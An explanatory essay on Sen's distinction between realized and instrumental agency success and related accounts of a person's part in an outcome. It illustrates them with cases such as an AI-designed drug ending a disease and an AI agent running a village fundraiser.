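# Realized and instrumental agency success when AI achieves people's goals

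## Sen's distinction between a goal being met and a person meeting it

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, distinguished in 1992 between two ways a person can succeed in pursuing a goal, which he called realized agency success and instrumental agency success. A person has realized agency success when something they value and aim at comes about, whatever caused it. They have instrumental agency success when they also played an active part in bringing it about. Sen was writing about inequality, poverty and freedom, but the distinction is now also useful for thinking about AI, because AI systems can now achieve some of the goals that people have spent their working lives pursuing.

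Suppose a biologist has worked for twenty years to end a parasitic disease. She has raised the money, trained the field staff and taken two drugs through trials that failed. Then an AI system designs a third drug, health services hand it out, and within a few years nobody has the disease. What she wanted has happened, so in Sen's terms she has realized agency success. Whether she also has instrumental agency success depends on whether her work helped end the disease, which we can't tell from the details so far.

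She may also be delighted, out of a job, or both. Sen treats this as a separate matter because it concerns how her own life is going, and a person's life can go badly even when their goals are met.

### Agency and well-being, achievement and freedom

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen described well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Well-being covers how well the person's own life goes, while agency covers what the person can do "in line with his or her conception of the good". Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, takes that phrase as a starting point. Sen also distinguished achievement, which is what actually comes about, from the freedom to achieve, which is what a person is in a position to bring about. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, combines the two distinctions to produce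 four concepts.

Well-being achievement is the quality of the life a person actually leads. The biologist, for example, eats well and is in good health. Sen calls such achieved states and activities functionings. Well-being freedom is the range of functionings within her reach, which Sen calls her capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) includes travelling among its examples, and the biologist could travel even though she spends every holiday in the laboratory. Agency achievement is the realization of goals she has chosen and has reason to pursue, in her case the end of the disease. Agency freedom is her freedom to choose such goals and bring them about. For instance, she has a laboratory, a licence to run trials and government permission to enter the affected districts.

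Achievement and freedom are easiest to tell apart when the achievement stays fixed. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, used the example of the budget set, which is all the combinations of goods that a consumer can afford. Standard theory values the whole set at the worth of the one combination the consumer picks, so the consumer loses nothing if every other combination is removed. Sen objected that it is a logical mistake to conclude from this that the consumer's freedom has not changed. The consumer has less freedom, and the unchanged purchase does not settle whether that loss matters to them.

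Agency achievement can go up while well-being goes down. Alkire's example is a person who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter, which advances a goal the volunteer cares about but leaves the volunteer tired and anxious. Sen also thought it likely, perhaps inevitable, that an integrated person's well-being would respond to that person's role as an agent. The biologist might be happier for the news that the disease has gone, or she might feel that her days have lost their point, but her goal has been met in both cases.

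Which goals count is less settled. Keleher quotes Sen's measure of agency achievement, success in pursuing "the totality of her considered goals and objectives", and gives examples such as owning a sports car, having one's children thrive and the demise of one's enemies. On Keleher's account, the person must have chosen the goal autonomously, and someone else's goal counts only if the person has also made it their own. Alkire reads Sen more strictly, as requiring goals that people both value and have reason to value. Murder fits badly with this reading, and Alkire adds that a concept of agency that excludes evil is of little use for studying oppression or theft. The passages Alkire quotes favour the stricter reading, because Sen denies in them that something counts merely because it appeals to someone. The difference does not matter for goals such as ending a disease or a war, which count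 on either reading. An agency goal, then, is anything a person values and aims at on reflection, whether or not it benefits them.

### The two definitions

Sen (1992) distinguished two kinds of agency achievement, realized and instrumental agency success, in a short section of *Inequality Reexamined* titled "Agency, Instrumentality and Realization". Sen's examples are a country's independence and the elimination of famines, which are public ends too large for one person to bring about alone. If someone wants famines to end and they do, this counts as realized agency success for them even if they played no part in it. For it to count as instrumental agency success, they must also have helped end the famines.

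Sen used the word "instrumental" in two senses, which can mislead. In the 1987 lecture, freedom has instrumental importance as a means to other ends, such as a higher standard of living, and intrinsic importance as an end in its own right. Sen's example of the instrumental defence was Milton Friedman, who praised freedom mainly for being so productive. In "instrumental agency success", the word describes the person, as when somebody is instrumental in getting a law through parliament. Someone can therefore use the term and still think that taking part has great value in itself, not only as a means.

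The definitions are simple enough to write out. Let *i* be a person and *G* one of that person's agency goals.

- Realized agency success: *i* has it with respect to *G* if and only if *G* obtains.
- Instrumental agency success: *i* has it with respect to *G* if and only if *G* obtains and *i* had an active part in bringing *G* about.

The definition of instrumental success includes the whole definition of realized success and adds a condition, which is why Keleher calls instrumental success a subset of realized success. It is a proper subset if at least one goal comes about without the person's help, since that goal is a realized success but not an instrumental one.

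Realized and instrumental success need not rise and fall together. A person with ten goals might, in a world without AI, achieve three by her own work and never see the other seven come about. If AI systems achieve all ten before she gets to any, her realized successes rise from three to ten and her instrumental successes fall from three to zero. Because instrumental successes are a subset of realized ones, they can never outnumber them, but the gap between the two counts can be any size.

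The definitions also leave the content of *G* open. Alkire quotes Sen as saying that agency is "not tied to any one type of aim", so a person's goal may be to do something personally. If the biologist's goal is that *she* ends the disease, then it is not met when an AI system ends the disease without her. Realized and instrumental success coincide for goals of this kind. It is a large question how many goals are like this once people include in their descriptions how the result comes about and who does the work.

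Agency freedom differs from both realized and instrumental agency success. Suppose a political prisoner wants her country's independence but can do nothing for it. If she hears in her cell that the country has become independent, she has realized success with almost no freedom to pursue the goal. A campaigner with money, allies and a free press may have a great deal of agency freedom and still fail completely.

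### What the distinction is for

Keleher explains that realized and instrumental agency success let Sen formally distinguish having one's objectives realized from participating in their realization. That difference mattered to Sen's work on development. Alkire quotes his demand that people be seen as "actively involved" in shaping their own destiny, and not just as recipients of what clever development programmes provide. Suppose two villages want clean water. A contractor drills a well for one, while the residents of the other raise the money and dig their own. If the water is equally good, the villages have equal realized success, but only the second has instrumental success, because its residents helped bring about the result.

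One reason to keep the broader notion is that most of what people care about beyond their own households is outside any single person's control. A measure that recognized only personal contributions would give almost no weight to the end of a famine in the lives of the millions who had hoped for it. Sen made a related point about freedom in the Dewey Lectures: people depend on one another so much that they cannot exercise many liberties separately. Sen therefore allowed that people can have "effective freedom" even when others are in control, provided that the others do what those people would choose, and do it for that reason. Keleher accepts effective freedom but thinks that Sen went too far with realized success. In Keleher's view, an outcome is not an achievement of a person's agency if that person had no purposive part in it.

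Sen also had an ethical reason for caring about a person's own part. Alkire reports Sen's discussion of a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can either watch a bandit kill twenty people or kill one of them himself and so save the others. Other people have a straightforward reason to be glad if Jim kills the one. The number of survivors is the same from Jim's point of view, but Sen wrote that he must also "take serious note of his own responsibility" for a death.

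Alkire sets this part of Sen's account aside because it concerns how to evaluate a state of affairs, not agency as such, and remarks that killings fit poorly with a concept built around goals that people have reason to value. The objection to the example is fair, but the underlying idea does not require a killing. A doctor who has cured a patient has a different relation to the recovery than a neighbour who is merely pleased to hear of it, although both wanted the patient to live and both got what they wanted. "Instrumental agency success" is a name for the doctor's relation to the result when the result is good, but the concept leaves open how much that relation is worth.

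### Peace in two countries

Keleher illustrates the definitions with two wars. A person wants the violence to end in both country A and country B. She takes part in the peace process for A. On Keleher's account, starting a campaign or lobbying politicians would be enough, and she need not negotiate the cease-fire herself. She has no involvement in B. If both wars end, both outcomes count as realized agency success for her, but only the end of the war in A counts as instrumental agency success.

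The example works only if the two conflicts are unrelated, as Keleher stipulates. If the settlement in A had served as a model for the one in B, or had cut off the supply of weapons to B, her work on A might have given her some part in the peace in B.

Both of Keleher's wars end. Letting them go on instead fills out the remaining possibilities.

| | The person took an active part | The person took no part |
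|---|---|---|
| **The goal comes about** | Instrumental success, and therefore realized success too. She campaigned for peace in A, and A is at peace. | Realized success only. She did nothing about B, and B is at peace. |
| **The goal does not come about** | Effort without result, and neither kind of success. She campaigned for peace in A, and the fighting goes on. | Neither success nor effort. She did nothing about B, and the fighting goes on. |

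The lower left cell is odd because someone who has campaigned for decades against a war that continues has the same agency success, of either kind, as someone who did nothing. That sounds harsh, but these are meant to be measures of success, not of merit or devotion. Sen's other concepts cover part of what these measures leave out. In the Dewey Lectures, as Alkire explains them, a person has control when they can make the choices and direct the procedures, whether or not the desired result follows. So the failed campaigner may have had a good deal of control, and perhaps agency freedom too, despite having no agency success.

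The biologist spent twenty years in that cell, working on a goal that had not come about. When the AI system's drug ends the disease, her case moves to the upper row, but her work alone does not put her in the cell for instrumental success. Taking an active part means something slightly different in each row. In the lower row it can only mean effort, since there is no result that anyone could have contributed to. In the upper row it has to mean effort that helped to produce the result. Otherwise, anyone who had ever worked on a problem would have instrumental success as soon as a stranger solved it by unrelated means.

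Where she lands depends on facts that the story leaves out. She moves straight up if, for example, the AI system learned from her two failed trials which compounds to avoid, or if the health services could hand out the new drug so quickly because she had trained the people who carried it from village to village. If the disease would have ended on the same day and in the same way had she never begun, she moves up and across, into the cell of the person who wanted peace in B and did nothing about it.

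## What part a person must play for the success to be theirs

Sen's definition of realized agency success requires nothing of the person except having the goal. Keleher uses the example of a chocolate cake to argue that this makes the concept too broad.

### Cake by accident

Alex wants chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one. Under Sen's definition, Alex has realized agency success whatever Bailey's reason was. In Keleher's examples, Bailey might not know that Alex wanted cake, might have baked it to please somebody else, or might have wanted a different cake and picked up the wrong mix. Alex succeeds even if Bailey thinks Alex is dieting and bakes the cake to make the diet fail.

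Keleher finds this hard to accept, because the cake is "the achievement of A's goal, but by B's agency" and reflects no power that Alex has. Keleher's doctoral dissertation, *Empowerment and International Development* (2007), had already required that the person be a "purposive causal factor" in the process. This condition excludes a case where Alex sighs at a bakery window and unintentionally gives Bailey the idea of baking a cake. It also excludes a case where Alex leaves a note asking for cake, but Bailey bakes one without ever seeing the note, so the request has no effect. Both cases lack an *own part*, meaning a purposive contribution by the person to bringing the goal about.

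Keleher suggests that if the accidental cake is not an agency achievement, it may be a well-being achievement or some other sort. Well-being fits the cake, since Alex gets to eat it, but it fits many other goals badly. Suppose a man hopes all his life that a distant war will end, does nothing about it, and dies a week before the cease-fire. The peace comes too late to improve his life, but it is still a realized success, because he cared about it and would have wanted it whether or not he lived to hear the news.

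Keleher infers that Sen holds the broad view from the word "success" and from Sen's general treatment of the idea. Keleher acknowledges in a footnote to the dissertation that she knows of no place where Sen explicitly claims that all realized agency success is agency achievement. Keleher also grants that the lucky outcomes may count as realizations of the person's objectives, and denies only that they are exercises of the person's agency.

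Someone defending Sen can accept nearly all of this. They can read realized success as a record of how a person's goals have fared, whether or not the person did anything to advance them. Sen has a separate concept for what the person did about those goals. Keleher seems right about the word, because "success" in ordinary English suggests that somebody succeeded at something, but the concept is still worth having.

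The choice of word matters when someone adds up agency achievements, because the label can lead them to mistake a run of lucky results for a sign of the person's power.

### When others act because the person wants it

Bailey might also bake the cake because Alex would want it. Alex still does nothing, but the result is no longer luck. It is an example of Sen's effective freedom, which lies between pure windfall and taking part. The accidental cakes are not examples of effective freedom, because Alex's wish was never Bailey's reason for baking.

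The person's wish need only be one of the reasons for the success. In Keleher's political version, a representative works for peace in a distant country because her constituents want peace, and their effective freedom grows. If she works for peace only because she owns a stake in an oil company that would profit from it, their effective freedom does not grow, even though the fighting still stops.

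Pettit (2001), a philosopher writing about Sen's approach, distinguishes two ways a person can be decisive between two outcomes. They have direct control when their choice settles which outcome happens, and indirect control when they make no choice but what they would have chosen settles it. A person can therefore have indirect control while asleep or abroad, as long as somebody else knows what they want and cares about it.

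In one variation on the cake example, Bailey wrongly believes that Alex prefers tiramisu and makes that instead. Alex enjoys it at least as much as the cake. On Keleher's account, Alex's well-being increases but Alex's agency does not, because Bailey acted on a preference that Alex did not have. In another variation, Bailey knows that Alex wants cake and tries to bake one, but burns it. Keleher thinks that Alex's agency still gains something, since Alex's intention was Bailey's reason for trying, but is unsure whether Sen would agree. Keleher suggests that Sen might say Alex achieved the goal of having Bailey work on Alex's behalf, but not the goal of having cake. That seems like a stretch, because Alex may never have had a goal about Bailey's efforts, and a burnt cake is not what Alex wanted.

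Researchers have tried to find this middle case in real households. *New working paper when is there power in not deciding* (2025), a notice from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), summarizes a study of family decisions in rural Kenya. The study covered 1,059 women and 808 men in 613 households, according to a World Bank post. For decisions in which a person took no direct part, the researchers asked whether the person still had what they call effective power. Men had it in 22% of such decisions and women in 13%. Wives who lived with their in-laws were less directly involved in decisions but had more effective power, while wives in polygamous households were more involved but had less.

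The Kenyan study counts two different things as effective power. Some people stay out of a decision because they trust the others to respect their preferences, which leaves them time and energy for something else. Others influence the decision through persuasion or other means, often because social norms or fear of a backlash keep them from deciding openly. Those who trust others to decide have effective freedom in its pure form, while those who influence the decision help bring about the result and so have a part of their own in it, even if nobody involved would say that they made the decision.

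Keleher ranks four of Sen's concepts by how robust a form of empowerment each reflects. Control ranks highest, as when a person negotiates a cease-fire and makes sure that it takes place. Instrumental success is second, effective freedom is third, and realized success, regardless of the person's role, is last. Alkire likewise reads Sen's account of agency as covering effective power as well as direct control.

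The order is a sensible rough guide, but it sorts cases by type and ignores degree. A woman who signed one petition for peace has instrumental success if the petition helped at all. A queen whose ministers make peace because they know she would want it has only effective freedom, so she ranks below the petitioner. That is odd if the ranking is supposed to track power. It makes more sense as a ranking of how much the person did, although the petitioner did very little.

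### The posted letter

More control is not always better. Keleher gives the example of a letter sent from Washington to Kampala. The sender has access to the international postal system but does not control it and would not want to. Choosing which of three Washington-area airports the letter leaves from would give the sender another option, but it would be a nuisance. People achieve more of what they want because the post office makes such choices for them.

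Keleher uses the letter to explain a distinction that David Crocker, a philosopher of international development, offers as an alternative to Sen's pair of concepts. A person exercises direct agency by carrying the letter to Kampala and handing it over, and indirect agency by addressing it and dropping it in a mailbox. Someone who mails the letter controls few of the steps between the mailbox and the door in Kampala, but the delivery still results from their action and fulfills their intention.

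Both direct and indirect agency involve effort and action by the person, so the accidental cake is neither. Crocker's distinction between what people do themselves and what they do through others therefore falls within what Sen calls instrumental success, and Crocker's account excludes pure luck. This fits Crocker's wider view of agency. *Agency, functioning, and capability* (Crocker, 2008) traces a change in Sen's concept from an empirical idea about human motivation to an ethical ideal of autonomy and action, and someone who holds that ideal has little reason to count a windfall as agency.

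Crocker (2008), in *Agency, Responsibility, and Consumption*, describes an ideal in which people are agents if and only if they can examine their options critically, decide for themselves, act to realize their purposes and have an impact on the world. The sender of the letter meets all four conditions, having thought about whether to write or phone, made the decision, posted the letter and got it delivered. Bailey bakes for Alex without being asked, so Alex has not acted.

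For this reason effective freedom and indirect agency are not quite the same, although Keleher calls them akin in a dissertation footnote. Keleher illustrates effective freedom with a family who honour a dead man's will by burying him in the family plot because he wanted it. But writing a will is a purposeful action, much like posting a letter. The example would show effective freedom without indirect agency only if the man had left no instructions and his family had buried him there because they knew him well enough to tell what he wanted.

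When people hand work to others, it also matters who makes the decisions, which the letter example obscures. The letter passes through many hands, but the sender wrote the words and the address, and the postal workers decide nothing important about it. A man who tells his assistant to send his mother something nice for her birthday involves only one other person, but the assistant decides what the gift is, what the card says and when it arrives. Fewer people stand between him and the result than in the letter writer's case, but he made a much smaller share of the decisions that shaped it.

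### The stages of a person's part

The size of a person's part is easier to see when the work is split into stages. Suppose a man raises the £40,000 needed to mend his village hall's roof himself. He chooses the goal, preferring the roof to the new heating some neighbours wanted. He plans an appeal with letters, a concert and a collection at the summer fair. He decides how much to spend on printing and whether to approach local firms. He executes the plan by writing the letters and knocking on doors. In March he checks the accounts, finds that the firms have given almost nothing, and corrects course by putting his effort into a second concert.

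Psychologists and philosophers divide up a person's role in similar ways. Albert Bandura's *Agency* lists four functions: forming intentions that include plans, looking ahead, regulating one's own conduct and examining oneself. Bandura was describing how people exercise agency in general, so his list has no separate entry for carrying out the plan, but regulating and examining oneself correspond fairly well to checking and correcting. Crocker's conditions cover examining the options, deciding and acting, and also require the action to have some effect.

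Choosing a goal cannot by itself count as playing an active part in achieving it. Everyone with an agency goal has chosen it, including the person in Keleher's example who wanted peace in country B and did nothing about it. If choosing were enough, every realized success would also be an instrumental success, and Sen's distinction would disappear. The person must also do something that connects the choice to the result, even if it is only telling somebody.

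Carrying out the action is not enough either. Keleher describes a voter who plans to vote for candidate X and meets armed supporters of X at the polls, who force her to do it. She casts the vote herself, for the candidate she wanted, but Keleher denies that this is an agency achievement because the threat violated her freedom in the process. The armed supporters took over the deciding stage, so her own earlier decision did not produce the vote.

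No obvious formula combines the stages into one number. Hours are a poor guide, since a volunteer who spends four evenings stuffing envelopes for the roof appeal may put in more time than the man who planned it. Counting stages is not much better. A patient who wants to walk without pain carries out only two stages, choosing the goal and, after hearing the risks, deciding on the operation. The surgeon does nearly everything else, but all of it depends on the patient's decision.

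Checking and correcting are easy to overlook because they leave little trace when a plan goes well. They matter because they keep a result tied to somebody's purpose when circumstances change. The man with the roof would probably have raised his money even if the first concert had failed, since he would have noticed and tried something else. Someone who started the appeal and walked away would have needed the first plan to work.

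### Three ways to measure a part

The simplest test of whether a person contributed to a result is *but-for dependence*, meaning that the result would not have happened without their actions. Lawyers use this test, and it gives sensible answers in plain cases. For example, if nobody else in the village would have raised money for the roof, the test counts the man who did as having contributed.

The but-for test fails when someone else would have stepped in. A woman sees smoke coming from a neighbour's kitchen and phones the fire brigade, which saves the house. A man across the street would have called a few seconds later if she had not. The house would have survived without her call, so on the but-for test she had no part in saving it. But she did have a part, because the fire engine came in answer to her call.

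The biologist's case differs if her work went unused, because nothing she did helped end the disease. The phone call did help bring about the result, and it was dispensable only because there was another way to reach the same result.

Votes are also a problem for the but-for test. Suppose that eleven people all vote for a proposal. If any one of them had not voted, it would still have passed by ten to nothing, so the test gives the absurd answer that nobody had a part in the unanimous decision.

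In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that deals with such cases, in a paper called *Responsibility and Blame*. They ask how far the actual situation is from one in which the result does depend on the person. Let *k* be the smallest number of changes to other facts that would produce such a situation. The person's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (*k* + 1),

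or zero if the person's act was not a cause of the result at all.

In the 11–0 vote, any given voter becomes decisive if five of the others switch sides, because the vote is then 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, the proposal would have failed if any one of the six supporters had voted the other way, so *k* is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. The five who voted against have a degree of 0. In an 8–3 vote, two of the other supporters must switch before a given supporter is decisive, so *k* is 2 and each supporter's degree is 1/3.

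The measure also handles the fire, but the answer depends on what the man across the street did. If both neighbours phoned and either call would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/2, because one change (removing his call) makes the result depend on hers. If he only stood ready to phone, her degree is 1, because the result depends on her call when his silence is held fixed, and Chockler and Halpern do not count leaving a fact as it was as a change.

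Degree of responsibility measures how close a person was to being decisive, which is worth knowing but is different from how much the person did. A voter who read every page of the proposal has the same degree as one who copied the person in the next chair, and both drop from 1 to 1/6 if the five opponents change their minds. The degrees are also not shares of the credit, since the six winners of the 6–5 vote have a degree of 1 each, which adds up to six.

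*Competent causation* is meant to fill that gap. The philosopher Gwen Bradford uses the term in her theory of why achievement is valuable, but it is useful for measuring a person's part in a result whatever one thinks of achievement's value. It requires that the person caused the result, and understood and guided what was happening while doing so. Suppose a man kicks his stopped boiler to get it going, and the kick happens to reconnect a loose wire. Without the kick, the house would have stayed cold. On the causal measures, his part is as large as that of a heating engineer who traces the fault and fixes the wire. But the engineer knew which wire was loose, and would have looked elsewhere if that wire had been sound.

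It is hard to say how much understanding to require. Nobody understands everything that leads from an action to its result, and the engineer may know little about how the gas reaches the house. Someone who posts a letter to Kampala doesn't know which aircraft will carry it, but they know what the letter says, who will read it and roughly when to worry if no answer comes. That seems to be enough, since it covers what makes the letter worth sending. So competence comes in degrees, and it depends on understanding the parts of the process where a different choice would have changed something the person cares about.

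### A campaign from two lines

Suppose the man with the leaking village hall gives the job to an AI agent, a system that can carry out a long task by itself using email, a web browser and other tools. He writes two lines telling it to raise £40,000 for the roof by the end of June, keep it legal and not pester anyone. The agent finds the names of past members in old newsletters, writes to 900 of them, opens a donation page and arranges for a choir to sing without a fee. In April it stops writing to local firms because they are not giving. By the end of June the hall has the money.

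He chose the goal, decided there would be a campaign, and set a deadline and two limits. The AI agent planned the campaign, made almost all the later decisions, carried out most of the work, and checked and corrected it. How large his part was depends on the measure and on some facts about the village. In the table, the treasurer of the hall has the same goal and access to the same AI agent.

| What happened | Did the result depend on him? | Degree of responsibility | Understanding and guidance |
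|---|---|---|---|
| He sent the two lines, and nobody else would have | Yes | 1 | Slight |
| He sent them, and the treasurer would have sent the same lines the next morning | No | 1 | Slight |
| He and the treasurer both sent them, and either message was enough | No | 1/2 | Slight |
| He sent them, nobody else would have, and he then read the plan, rewrote the appeal letter and checked the accounts every week | Yes | 1 | Considerable |

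The two causal measures give the same results in the top and bottom rows, though he worked for a minute in one and for months in the other, and the results would be the same if he had raised every pound by hand. Competent causation separates the top row from the bottom one, but it does not distinguish the first three rows, because what he understood does not depend on the treasurer's plans. A fair description of his part therefore needs to include both whether the money came in through his act and how much of the process he understood and steered.

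The donors' case shows the limits of the causal measures more clearly. Say that 450 people gave £100 each, for a total of £45,000. The appeal needed only 400 of them, so 50 other donors would have to drop out before any one gift became decisive. *k* is therefore 50, and each donor's degree of responsibility for reaching the target is 1/51. The man has a degree of 1 for writing two lines. If exactly 400 people had given £100, each donor would also have had a degree of 1 for a gift of the same size.

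He does have instrumental success in all four versions. Sen's definition requires an active part but sets no minimum size for it, and he sent the instruction on purpose and it led to the money. His agency was indirect, as it is when someone posts the letter. But the letter writer composed the letter, while this man could not have told a neighbour who had received an appeal in the hall's name or what it said. If the AI agent had misjudged the village, he would have found out only when the complaints arrived.

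People in charge have always relied on others to carry out their goals, but they often do more than the man did with his AI agent. When a bishop announces that the cathedral needs a new organ and his staff raise the money, everyone says that the bishop raised it. Often he did more than it seems, by picking the staff, hearing their reports and turning down their worse ideas. If he did none of that, people tend to say that somebody else really ran the appeal, and they would be right to say the same about the man and his AI agent.

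The length of the instruction is weak evidence of how much he understood. He might have lived in the village for thirty years and know that people there will give for a roof but not for heating, and that the last appeal collapsed because the organizers rang everybody twice. In that case, his instruction not to pester anyone kept the campaign from making the mistake most likely to ruin it, and the table's rating of "slight" is too low. A stranger could have typed the same two lines without knowing any of this, and would have got the same result on both causal measures.

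## Whether people's goals are ever only about outcomes

The man with the village hall wanted £40,000 for the roof, and he got it by typing two lines to an AI agent. But suppose he had promised his father, who built the hall, that he would raise the money by his own work. Then the hall would have a sound roof, but he would have broken his promise. Whether he succeeded depends on what his goal was as well as how large a part he played.

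Sen's definitions allow both goals that are only about outcomes, such as having a roof, and goals that include the person's own action, such as keeping a promise. How often people have realized success without instrumental success therefore depends on how many of their goals are of each kind.

### Two ways of describing an outcome

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He distinguished a culmination outcome, which is the end result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the actions, people and processes that produced it. Sen (2000), in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason*, applied the same distinction to ethics.

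Sen's simplest example is a long party with one very comfortable chair. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines a guest who would like to be given the chair but does not want to run to it before anyone else can. Her preferences, from best to worst, might be:

1. The host seats her in the comfortable chair.
2. She takes a plain chair.
3. She runs to the comfortable chair.

The best and worst of these have the same culmination outcome, since she ends up in the comfortable chair both times. A ranking of culmination outcomes would have to treat them as equal, so it could not place the plain chair between them. The guest's preferences are consistent, but someone who recorded only where she sat at each party might think they were inconsistent.

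*On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) quotes another of Sen's examples, in which a presidential candidate wants to win the election fairly. If she won by stuffing the ballot boxes, she would not achieve her goal.

Once a description of an outcome can include the process, it can include anything a person might care about. This has confused experts. The economist Kotaro Suzumura wrote in 2000 that Sen was still working within consequentialism, which judges things by their outcomes, but later wrote that Sen's approach rests on non-consequentialist information. Qizilbash traces disagreements of this kind to the two meanings of "outcome". In the comprehensive sense, which includes the process, every goal is trivially about an outcome. It is more useful to ask whether a culmination outcome, the end result alone, is ever enough to satisfy a goal.

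A goal can also concern the process without requiring the person who has it to take part. A woman who wants her brother's killer convicted after a fair trial would not be satisfied by a rigged verdict, but she doesn't want to judge the case herself, and strangers can achieve her goal. A father who wants his daughter to do her own homework has a goal that requires her effort, and he can defeat it by helping.

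Two kinds of goal matter most here. A culmination outcome is enough to fully meet an *outcome-only goal*, so anyone could meet it for the person. A *participation goal* includes the person's own part in achieving it, as the promise about the roof does.

### Arjuna and Jim

Sen's main example of why a person's own part matters comes from the *Mahabharata*, an Indian epic. Arjuna, a great warrior, is about to fight a family who have usurped the kingdom. He believes his cause is just and that his side will win, but he tells Krishna, his adviser, that it might be better to let the usurpers rule. Krishna replies that Arjuna has a duty to fight whatever the consequences.

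Sen thinks Arjuna's doubts deserve more weight than Krishna gives them. Arjuna is troubled that a great many people will die, that he will have to kill many of them himself, and that he is fond of some of them. Any observer could share his concern about the number of deaths. His other two concerns depend on his own role and relationships, which a description of the culmination outcome leaves out.

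Anderson (2012), in *Sen and the Bhagavad Gita*, objects that the battle would take place even without Arjuna. His army would probably be destroyed, at least as many people would die, and the unjust side would win. Anderson also thinks Arjuna has lost his nerve and is worried about the sin he would incur, not about the suffering of his relatives. A reply, *The Bhagavadgītā, Sen, and Anderson* (2015), argues that Arjuna's reasons are cogent, even if they do not settle what he should do.

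Anderson's point about the battle weakens the case for withdrawing, but it makes the example better illustrate the difference between the two kinds of outcome. If as many people will die whether or not Arjuna fights, the number of deaths gives him no reason to stay out. Any remaining reason must come from what he himself would be doing, and to whom. Whether that reason is respectable or mere concern for his own purity is a separate question, and the same doubt arises about people who want to do good personally.

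Scanlon (2001), in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's Philosophy*, applies Sen's treatment of Arjuna to Jim, who can save a group of villagers by killing one of them. If a killing were equally bad from everyone's point of view, no matter who committed it, Jim should obviously kill the one villager, because one killing is less bad than many. Jim faces a dilemma if he has reason to give extra weight to a killing he commits himself. Sen holds that Jim must take his own role into account, but Scanlon reads him as leaving open whether that role could matter enough to justify refusing.

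Scanlon adds that Jim's role counts both for and against refusing, because if Jim refuses, he is also involved, less directly, in the deaths of all the villagers. Scanlon thinks that saying those deaths were simply not Jim's doing would be too close to Krishna's position.

Sen concludes that people with different roles in an event need not value it the same way. He says it would be absurd to insist that Othello see Desdemona's death exactly as Lodovico does, because Othello killed her.

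Arjuna, Jim and Othello all have reason to regret their part in an outcome, which makes it plausible that people can also have reason to be glad of their part in one. But being glad of a part does not show that the goal included playing it. A woman who taught her brother to read might have wanted only for him to be able to read, and come to treasure her part in it later.

### Why nobody else can meet a participation goal

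Let *E* be an end result, such as the roof fund reaching £40,000. Let *P* be the fact that person *i* took an active and purposive part in bringing *E* about. If *i* has an outcome-only goal, then *G* is just *E*. If *i* has a participation goal, then *G* is *E* and *P* together. For a participation goal, realized and instrumental success always coincide:

1. Suppose that *i* has realized success with respect to *G*. Then *G* obtains, so both *E* and *P* obtain.
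2. Because *P* obtains, *i* took an active part in bringing *E* about.
3. In doing so, *i* also took an active part in bringing *G* about, because *G* consists of *E* and *i*'s contribution to it.
4. So *G* obtains and *i* had an active part in bringing it about. That is instrumental success.
5. Conversely, instrumental success includes realized success by definition.

It also follows that nobody else can make *G* true while *i* does nothing. If *i* does nothing, *P* is false, so *G* is false too, however good the end result is.

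This rules out replacing the person, but not helping them. The man could keep his promise even if a neighbour stuffed the envelopes and a choir sang for free. How much help he can accept depends on what he promised. If "by my own work" meant writing the letters and knocking on doors, and he only sends two lines to an AI agent, he has instrumental success with respect to the money but neither kind of success with respect to the promise.

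With an outcome-only goal, *E* can obtain whether or not *P* does, so a person can have realized success without instrumental success. Even so, sometimes nobody else can do the work. Suppose a widow wants her husband's safe open, and only she knows the combination. For now, she has to open it herself. But if a locksmith drills through the door while she is out, she has what she wanted. A better tool can replace her, unlike the man who has to keep his promise himself, because her goal is only that the safe be open.

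In an earlier example, AI systems achieved all ten of a person's goals without her help. That is possible only if none of the ten is a participation goal. If four are, AI systems can achieve at most six without her, and the other four will stay unmet until she takes part.

The proof is short because a participation goal includes the person's part by definition. It is much harder to tell which goals are participation goals, since people rarely specify that they must do the thing themselves when they describe what they want.

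### The substitution test

One way to test whether a person's goal is only about an outcome is to imagine that a stranger had brought about the outcome, with everything else the same, and ask whether the person would consider the goal fully met. If so, the goal did not include the person's own part in achieving it.

"Everything else the same" includes the quality of the result, when it is finished, what it costs and who gets the public credit. If a stranger plants someone's garden and she dislikes it because the roses are in the wrong place, she is complaining about the result, so her complaint does not show that she wanted to plant them herself.

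A goal can also be fully met without pleasing the person who holds it. A lifeboat volunteer may feel useless after a summer with no emergencies, but if his goal was for everyone to get home safely, it was met. Asking what a person would do after a stranger achieves the outcome can help show which kind of goal they have. Someone with an outcome-only goal can stop, because there is nothing left to do, while someone with a participation goal would look for another chance or be sorry to have missed this one.

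| Goal | What a stranger could provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Curing one's child | The cure | Nothing |
| Ending a famine | Food, and an end to the deaths | Nothing |
| Writing a novel | A finished novel, perhaps a better one | Having written it |
| Raising a child | A healthy, happy adult | Having been the parent |
| Being a loyal friend | Company and a lift to the hospital | One's own loyalty |
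| Winning a game | Play good enough to win | Having won |

Curing one's child is the clearest example of a goal that is only about the outcome. Most people would be disturbed if a mother learned that a doctor she had never met had cured her daughter and felt that her goal was only partly met. Even if she had spent ten years researching the disease and badly wanted to find the cure herself, that would be a further goal, which she would presumably give up at once to have her daughter well.

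Whether the goal of writing a book is only about the outcome depends on what the person means. A woman who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants if somebody else writes it. A man who says "I want to get this book written" may only want people to know about his grandmother's life, and a hired writer could achieve that for him. They could describe their goals in the same words and not discover the difference until someone offers to do the writing.

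The test is hard to apply to loyalty, because replacing the friend with a stranger also removes the friend's loyalty, which was supposed to stay the same. That is enough to show that the goal includes the friend. The stranger could still meet a related goal, such as getting the patient to hospital on time.

Raising a child is a harder case. Parents who give up a baby for adoption because they cannot look after it may get much of what they wanted when the child thrives, and still lose the chance to raise the child themselves, which they also wanted very much. These two parts of the goal are also hard to separate once the child is older. A six-year-old is attached to particular people, so a stranger who took over would change the child's life as well as the parents'.

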